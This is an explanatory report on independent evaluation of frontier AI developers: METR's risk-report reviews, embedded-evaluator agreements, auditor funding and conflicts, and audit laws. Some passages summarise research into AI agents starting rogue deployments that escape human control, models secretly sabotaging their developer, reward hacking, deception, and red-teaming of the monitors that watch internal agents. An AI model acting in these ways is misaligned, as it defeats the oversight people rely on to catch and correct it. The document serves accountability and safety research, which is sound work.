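A risk report is a developer's argument about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. METR published its first review of one, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in 2025. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both the unredacted and redacted drafts so that METR could judge whether the cuts would mislead the public.

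In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in the same way and found that it mostly presented the evidence clearly.

METR's next review was much more critical of Anthropic's claim, in a February report, that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for the results to be informative, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) considered this sample too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

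METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic then planned changes to the public report, and METR published a second review that took them into account. METR advised readers to use the first review, which assessed the report as METR originally received it.

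This is good evidence that a reviewer with inside access can still criticise its host in public. METR also caught an error that most readers of the report could not have found, because they did not have the survey responses. But in this kind of review the developer chooses the subject and supplies most of the evidence, so the review may also omit an important risk that the company leaves out of its report. This review also appeared about three months after the report it criticised, when customers were already using the model.

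### Four companies share their internal models

In early 2026 METR ran a pilot that examined whole companies, starting from a question METR had chosen itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examines whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information on how their staff used and monitored AI and how fast their models were improving. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop.

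METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public details that METR could disclose. METR left any unapproved details out of the public report. Each company received a draft of that report a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to comments, but no company had the right to approve it. METR called this a meaningful improvement over earlier agreements, which had required it to submit some reports for approval.

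METR made several concessions in return for access. A company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information, so readers would not have known if a fifth company had joined and then left. Companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It removed some interesting supporting details without saying where.

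METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

These admissions make the report more credible, because few auditors describe their own compromises so openly. The lack of comparisons is still a serious loss, because a customer or legislator would want to know which company monitored its agents worst. A finding about four companies together also lets each company assume it applies mainly to the others. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for disclosure.

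METR tried working inside a developer months before any chief executive promised to embed evaluators. A member of Anthropic's staff had separately arranged for METR to attack the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. METR's report calls this an "embedded red-teaming exercise".

### From pledge to contract

On 12 September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, each pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Both companies also made promises about publication. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

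The AI Evaluator Forum set out what such promises should include in an open letter of 18 September. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Forum wants evaluators to have the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, and to be able to speak directly to the company's board. It would let developers redact intellectual property, customers' data and dangerous details, but only through a process with a time limit. It also calls for several evaluators at each company, and for protecting them against lawsuits or loss of funding over unwelcome findings.

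The companies began negotiations with very different positions. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that embedded evaluators might carry secrets to a rival. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

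Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it would let evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish, but would keep the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and was not asking to approve whole reports. By 8 October, according to one source, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. A week later, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR.

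### The two sets of terms

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Ideally, they would understand the company's systems as well as the company does.

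Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. The highest tier has similar publication rights and adds access close to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in that tier so far, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

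OpenAI announced separate agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo, Goodfire and METR, and Transluce gives its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. All four agreements are narrower than METR's agreement with Anthropic.

| | Anthropic and METR (15 October) | OpenAI's pilots (16 November) |
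|---|---|---|
| Team | Six METR staff | Six people from Apollo; OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team |
| Duration | Anthropic compares it to the permanent posting of examiners in large banks | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce, from early December |
| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can use, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Chosen for each pilot; METR sees records from one large training run, and Transluce sees a handful of models and selected evaluations |
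| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Researchers provide context; Apollo may publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Who sets the questions | METR chooses its methods and criteria | Each agreement fixes a scope; METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run |
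| Redaction | Anthropic may require redactions in narrowly defined categories | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information; for Apollo, an unfavourable finding is not enough reason |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks, incidents or practices | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Disputes | METR may question a redaction publicly without revealing the content | Transluce can appeal to executives and then to a board committee; Apollo and Transluce may explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

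Under a narrow pilot agreement, Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. Apollo divides this into four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that determined testing does not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. To check the first claim, for example, Apollo can look at training data and records of the changes OpenAI made during training, which provide evidence that testing a finished model would not. Apollo will publish two reports, which must include the questions it was unable to assess.

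The rule on conversations with employees may be the most restrictive part of Apollo's terms. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if it finds the gap in the logs or OpenAI formally confirms it. Otherwise, Apollo can only say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. It is sensible to ban Apollo from repeating rumours, and Apollo should check what it hears anyway. But employees are the best source on company politics, such as pressure to meet a launch date, which often don't appear in any log.

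Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test). It has a better route for complaints than most evaluators because it can take disputes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its full, unredacted report. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any access beyond the agreed minimum, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its findings. It will also describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard.

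METR's assessment for OpenAI concerns misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including any that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitoring again.

Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), has a different job from the others. It will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for them, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he is right. Counting Goodfire's pilot as an audit would be misleading, however useful it is to OpenAI.

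METR has agreements with both companies. If either has adopted the proposed ban on working at two laboratories at once, the ban presumably applies to individual evaluators and not to METR as a whole. Companies have good reason to want such a ban, or a cooling-off period before an evaluator moves to a rival. But few people are qualified to do this work, and someone who has worked inside only one developer can't tell whether its practices are unusually good or bad.

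### Does OpenAI's offer match its pledge?

The November agreements do not meet Altman's promise to match Anthropic. Transluce, one of the four evaluators OpenAI chose, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary pilots and thinks well of the partners. But he notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger promise, and he suspects the company is retreating from that promise. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable.

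OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. According to Transluce, the two organisations intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. OpenAI could also point out that there is no agreed standard for what an embedded evaluator should be able to see. Even Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

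Starting with limited pilots has some merit. A small team with broad access may spend months learning where things are, while METR can start on the records of a single training run straight away. But if METR traced some misbehaviour to an earlier training run, it would have to ask OpenAI for access to that run as well.

The lack of a standard is a weaker excuse, because the September pledge already contained a usable measure in the access OpenAI's own employees have, which OpenAI knows. It may have good reasons to move towards that level of access gradually, but it has not reached it yet. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of embedding, since some of the most serious risks arise before a model is released. Transluce can test such a model and tell the board committee what it found, but the public will learn only about models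 that OpenAI has already released.

Google, Meta and xAI have also taken steps towards outside access. Google and Meta shared internal models for the Frontier Risk Report, and METR's *Featured Research*, a list of its assessments, names xAI among the companies that have given METR access and free use of their models. All three companies signed the White House Accord, with its promise of an outside auditor. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter cites public statements in favour of embedding by Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. These steps are worth less than a published agreement, because outsiders can't hold a company to a social media post.

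### What Anthropic still holds back

Anthropic has offered METR the widest access that any developer has announced in detail, but the offer excludes the model's architecture, or design. This is understandable, since the architecture is among the company's most valuable secrets, though some questions about risk may depend on it. For example, if the architecture let a model do more of its reasoning internally, its written chain of thought would be less useful as a warning.

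The other evaluators have much less access. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement about editorial control or with SecureBio's own rule that a developer may not remove an unfavourable finding. Anthropic says that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship, though SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review.

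Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter says an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, and Accenture does not meet that condition.

The size of METR's team is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". They receive as much paperwork as an employee does and must also design their own tests, so he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. He adds that large banks have rotating teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. This is a fair objection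 to calling the arrangement a full audit, but six people can still investigate a few well-chosen questions thoroughly, especially if employees tell them where to look.

In its work at Anthropic between August and October, METR held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staff time at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the project began well before the embedding programme and is separate from it.

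METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Its main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores have grown at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also roughly guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the overall acceleration. When METR included other developers' models, the scores grew at only 1.4 times their earlier rate. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less specialised for tests than its rivals'.

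Outsiders could not have made this estimate as well from public information, because the data included several models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the underlying rate of progress has not changed, apart from a single jump. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

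METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote in private. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the August risk report than in the public one that the speed-up was below a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement left out Anthropic's doubt, though it was not false. The omission mattered because a doubling of the pace was one of the conditions in Anthropic's own research threshold.

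The public can check very little of this work. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

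McCandlish defended the cuts in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. This is a serious argument, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter also allows redactions to protect intellectual property and public safety. But the same argument would justify removing almost any detailed evidence about the pace of research, and Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, also had a commercial reason to use it.

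The written terms for METR's six embedded staff limit redactions more strictly, allowing Anthropic to redact only narrowly defined categories of information. But its October announcement describes details of computing power and training as too commercially sensitive to publish. If the permitted categories include those details, METR's reports from inside the company could lose much the same evidence as the November report did.

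## Who pays the auditors, and does it bias their findings?

Listed companies choose and pay the accountants who audit their books. This auditee-pays model is common in other industries too, and it gives auditors a reason to go easy on their clients. Frontier AI has only partly adopted it. Donors fund much of the best-known outside evaluation, though developers have started to pay some evaluators directly. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer needs the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public.

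### Where the money comes from

METR relies mostly on donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, CNBC reported, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. METR lists foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute among its donors, and it earns a little from advising the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, and OpenAI did not pay for METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. METR also turns down donations from employees of frontier developers.

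The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage runs, has a looser funding rule than METR. It refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits for using six companies' models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It has also taken donations from employees of leading AI companies, who gave some of the $7.5 million it had raised when The Decoder published *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage said these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but staff of AI companies often own shares in their employers, a possible conflict of interest that METR's rule avoids.

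Donors also pay for work that a public authority needs. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, describes a $500,000 grant to the non-profit FAR.AI for tests of whether models manipulate people. The tests are for the EU AI Office, which Founders Pledge says lacks the capacity to enforce the safety standards itself.

Much of the auditors' funding comes from a few sources. The research group Epoch AI lists a single gift of $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026 on its *Support us* page. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, to the organisations that ran them and their funders. Developers ran 68 per cent of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly in the rest, and developers fund some of the outsiders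 that help to evaluate them. The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose, but it suggests that a change in one large donor's priorities could weaken several evaluators at once.

Some evaluators have turned to investors for funding. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests for particular industries, raised $40 million in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Apollo Research announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Investors eventually want a return, and an AI evaluator's most likely customers or buyers are AI companies. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, but another evaluator might hope for such an offer and avoid offending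 the potential buyer.

Large consultancies have plenty of staff but also a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic directly pays Faculty, which is owned by Accenture, for its work as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic said the work was too important and urgent to wait for a better arrangement. If Anthropic's joint business with Accenture becomes worth much more than the evaluation, Accenture will have more to lose from a harsh report than Faculty's fee.

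### What donations cannot buy

An evaluator funded by donations does not need a developer's money, but it may still need the developer to give it access again. METR acknowledged this in a disclosure that NPR quoted, writing that its work with non-public models and its free use of computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project the disclosure covered had close relationships with company employees.

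Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand, but METR and Redwood Research have described the same pressure in their own work. After OpenAI commented on their report on the Hugging Face break-in, they edited it for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. According to the Indian Express, they said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They said that apart from OpenAI's redactions they had removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings.

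METR received no fee for that report, so payment can't explain the caution. The evaluators say the effect was more on how they presented their findings than on what they found. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the drafts. Tone and emphasis matter more than they might seem to, since most readers of a technical report remember how alarming it sounded.

AVERI's test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in the summer of 2026 is another example of unpaid work on a developer's terms. AVERI ran the test on the kind of sealed hardware that OpenMined had earlier tried with Anthropic, gave its findings to Google in confidence, and published no safety score. This was reasonable because the purpose was to try out the method, but customers learned nothing about the model's safety.

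Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would leave evaluators with fewer people to tell them where to look.

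Evaluators are in a weak position to ask for better terms because developers can choose a less demanding evaluator instead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's freedom to give each of its four assessors different terms. The article discloses that the magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the criticism is sound.

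### When does honesty pay?

A small model shows how money and access affect the same decision. It is an illustration with invented numbers.

An auditor who finds a serious problem can report it or play it down. If the developer brings the auditor a profit of $2 million a year and would normally stay for another five years, the relationship is worth $10 million, ignoring interest. If an honest report makes the developer 40 percentage points more likely to dismiss the auditor, the expected cost of reporting honestly is 0.4 × $10 million, or $4 million.

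An auditor that plays the problem down also risks exposure, which would cost it $30 million because other clients would no longer trust it. If the chance of exposure is p, the expected loss is p × $30 million. Honesty is more profitable when this loss exceeds $4 million, or when p is above about 13 per cent (4 ÷ 30).

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time and keeps the $30 million loss.

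| Situation | Expected cost of an honest report | Honesty pays if exposure is likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays the auditor | $4 million | 13% |
| The auditor also makes $10 million a year from consulting for the developer | $24 million | 80% |
| Two similar clients would react to the report in the same way | $12 million | 40% |
| A pool pays, but the developer can keep out auditors it dislikes, so the added chance of losing the work is 20 points | $2 million | 7% |
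| A pool pays and chooses, and the developer must admit whoever it sends, so the added chance is 2 points | $0.2 million | 0.7% |

A pool helps mainly by making it harder for the developer to punish the auditor. The developer can still provide the money, as long as an honest report doesn't put the auditor's next contract at risk. If the developer can refuse entry, a pool solves only part of the problem.

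The same calculation applies to a non-profit that charges nothing. It may value five more years of access as highly as a commercial firm values $10 million, because it can't do the work its donors support without access. If so, it faces the same 13 per cent threshold as the firm.

Today's tests are mostly much smaller than the audit in the example. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 in total, so the profit from one gives an auditor little reason to bias its findings. Keeping its access probably matters more. However, an auditor that leaves something out may be unlikely to be caught, because most of the evidence is confidential. The omission would come to light only through an accident, a leak or a second evaluator.

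The model also doesn't account for unintentional bias, which is common. An auditor who likes the client's staff and hopes to be rehired may give them the benefit of the doubt. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, argue that dependence can weaken scrutiny without outright fraud, and cite research finding that financial auditors are biased towards what management wants.

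### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that having companies pay their own auditors distorts the findings comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state requires many polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private environmental auditor, whom the plant traditionally chose and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

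The researchers randomly selected about half of the experiment's 473 plants for a new arrangement and left the others with the old one. Under the new arrangement, the researchers assigned auditors at random, so plants could not choose their own, and a central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the plants, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

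Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference did not come only from recruiting more honest people.

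Plants under the new arrangement also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of regulatory action.

These results are strong evidence that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked can change what they report. They don't show which part of the new arrangement had the largest effect, because the experimenters introduced the parts together. A pooled fund for AI audits without back-checks would therefore be an untested remedy.

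Frontier AI also has far fewer developers and evaluators than Gujarat has factories and environmental auditors. Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy non-profit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and many of them specialise. A lottery to assign a study of biological risk might have only two or three qualified entrants. The winner would expect to evaluate the same developer again soon, so it would still have a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. Random assignment would also sometimes replace a team that had spent months learning how a company works.

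Back-checking AI audits would also be harder. An engineer can return to a chimney and take a comparable reading, but a second AI evaluator would need the same version of the model, the same tools and enough time. Even then, two honest experts might disagree about what the results mean. A pool could start with the easier checks, such as rerunning tests on a saved version or rereading a sample of the transcripts.

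The biggest difference is that Gujarat's plants were legally required to submit audits, and the regulator could punish them for what the audits revealed. A frontier developer can currently refuse access to an assigned evaluator it dislikes, and may face no penalty for what an honest report reveals. Gujarat is therefore better evidence of the danger of letting developers hire their own auditors than of how well a voluntary pool would work.

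The Gujarat experiment does not prove that AI evaluators are as unreliable as the auditors it studied. METR depends on Anthropic for access, but it still published criticism of the company's evidence on automated research.

### Enron, the accounting regulator and credit ratings

In 2000, the financial auditor Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the American energy company Enron and about $27 million from consulting and other work for it. Enron had hidden large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Koivula and Tlaie say that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

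Andersen lost its reputation, and soon afterwards its business, after auditing Enron. Fear of that loss should have kept the firm honest, but the partners who handled the Enron account depended on that client far more than the firm as a whole did. A large consultancy that evaluates an AI developer could have the same problem if the staff who manage the developer's account can influence the evaluation.

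The US Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which works mainly by making poor audits more likely to be exposed. Its inspectors recheck the evidence behind some of an accounting firm's past audits. In 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, they found that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. They choose riskier audits, so the figure overstates how common the problem is, but two decades of inspection have not ended poor auditing.

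Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could shop around for credit ratings. A bank selling mortgage-backed bonds could approach several rating agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating, so an agency with strict standards risked losing business to a rival. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities given the highest rating by the agency Moody's in 2006 were later downgraded. Shopping around doesn't explain all of these downgrades, because the agencies also misjudged the housing market. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, warns that AI audits could repeat the mistake made with credit ratings.

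### Who should choose, and who should pay

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool the money for evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie have worked out such a scheme in some detail. Each leading company would contribute a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05 per cent, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even the lower sum should cover an audit at one of the higher assurance levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and replace them after a set period.

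Koivula and Tlaie see an encouraging precedent in the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. But boiler owners had good reason to want strict inspections because an explosion would wreck their own factories, whereas much of the damage from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who have nothing to do with its developer.

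A pooled fund can still depend on industry money. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding members together and provide the first funds. If all the contributors dislike a strict assessor, they may press the fund to avoid that assessor, and voluntary contributors can stop paying. A compulsory levy would be safer. The PCAOB gets most of its money from fees that listed companies and brokers must pay.

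Anthropic supports pooled funding in principle. When it announced Faculty's appointment in September, it said, "Long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources". It also said that METR and other non-profits planned to use their own money for trials of embedded evaluation. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting that it does not want to keep its present arrangement, but it set no deadline for changing it and could keep hiring its own evaluators indefinitely while still supporting a pool.

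Brundage has suggested both pooled funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Under this rule, a third party would assign the auditor and the developer would pay, so developers could not shop around. The rule would be easier to set up than a fund because nobody would have to agree on contributions. The third party would need to resist lobbying and know which evaluators are competent. It would also have to control reappointment, or the auditor would still need to please the developer to keep the work. Brundage says he is most confident that any explicit policy is better than drifting into a system of weak standards and auditors funded by the companies they audit.

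An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may soften a report, even if the evaluator's current employer is financially independent of that developer. Cooling-off periods address this conflict. Under US law, an accounting firm must wait a year before auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief came from that firm's audit team. A similar gap between assessing a developer and joining it would be sensible, but a long one would be hard on such a small profession. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Evaluation organizations could at least keep anyone who is discussing a job with a developer from assessing it.

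Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and is most useful before people rely on a result. OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, but Epoch revealed this only in December 2024, as OpenAI was announcing its o3 model's score on the test. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the questions. Readers would have wanted to know about the funding, although it did not make the score wrong. Even with prompt disclosure, a reader who learns that an evaluator has friends at the company can't tell how much to discount the report.

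By October, more than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which calls for several evaluators at each company. The signatories also urge developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.

Having several groups audit a developer may do more to keep findings honest than disclosure does. If two teams examine the same question, each knows that the other may report what it leaves out. A developer that dismisses one team for an unwelcome finding still has to deal with the other. But two teams that both want to be invited back may be cautious in the same way, and developers can choose not to follow the letter.

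Brundage and colleagues propose an auditor of auditors, which would be a check that doesn't depend on rival teams. It could reopen a sample of finished assessments and compare the evidence with the conclusions, as the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, does. It would need a legal right to see what the developer had shown the evaluator, and experts who don't come straight from the organisations they inspect. The PCAOB had trouble with staff moving the other way, when the accounting firm KPMG hired some of them and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly for using those lists.

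Without a law, none of these bodies could make a reluctant developer cooperate. Kokotajlo wants legislation to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Freedman favours government-licensed verifiers because he fears that evaluators who rely on AI companies for revenue will start "rubber-stamping stuff". OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, says the company would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments. Such a requirement can still leave developers to hire their own auditors. The new Illinois law, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit them.

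## Which laws require outside checks?

Illinois is the only American state that requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor, and the requirement starts in January 2028. California and New York make developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but let them decide how much to involve outsiders. The European Union's Code of Practice goes further than those two states by calling for outside tests of the models themselves, but companies don't have to sign it, and those that do can sometimes skip the tests. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require audits nationwide, but it has not passed, and one of its two main sponsors now wants to rewrite it so that stricter state laws stay in force.

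| Law | Companies covered | What an outsider must check | Criterion | Who receives the results | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | For signatories of the Code, each systemic risk, with exceptions | The Code, and risk limits the company sets | The EU's AI Office | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce the risk |
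| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Nothing | None | The Office of Emergency Services gets incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The framework and a report on each new model |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers above $500 million in yearly revenue | Nothing | None | A new office in the Department of Financial Services gets incident reports | The framework and a report on each new model |
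| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027; audits from January 2028) | Frontier developers above $500 million in yearly revenue | Compliance, every year | The Act's duties, including the company's own framework | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General | A redacted audit report |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (bill) | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the company followed its framework | The company's framework | The Commerce Department, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in | A summary and a redacted report |
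| FRONTIER Act, ongoing assessment (bill) | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the company's safeguards are adequate | Whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | The same officials | A summary and a redacted report |

The penalties also differ widely. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's limit is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The FRONTIER Act would also set a limit of $1 million per violation, but would count each day as a separate violation. A developer with a turnover of $50 billion could face a European fine of up to $1.5 billion. Maximum fines for a single continuing violation under the FRONTIER Act would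 take about four years to reach that amount.

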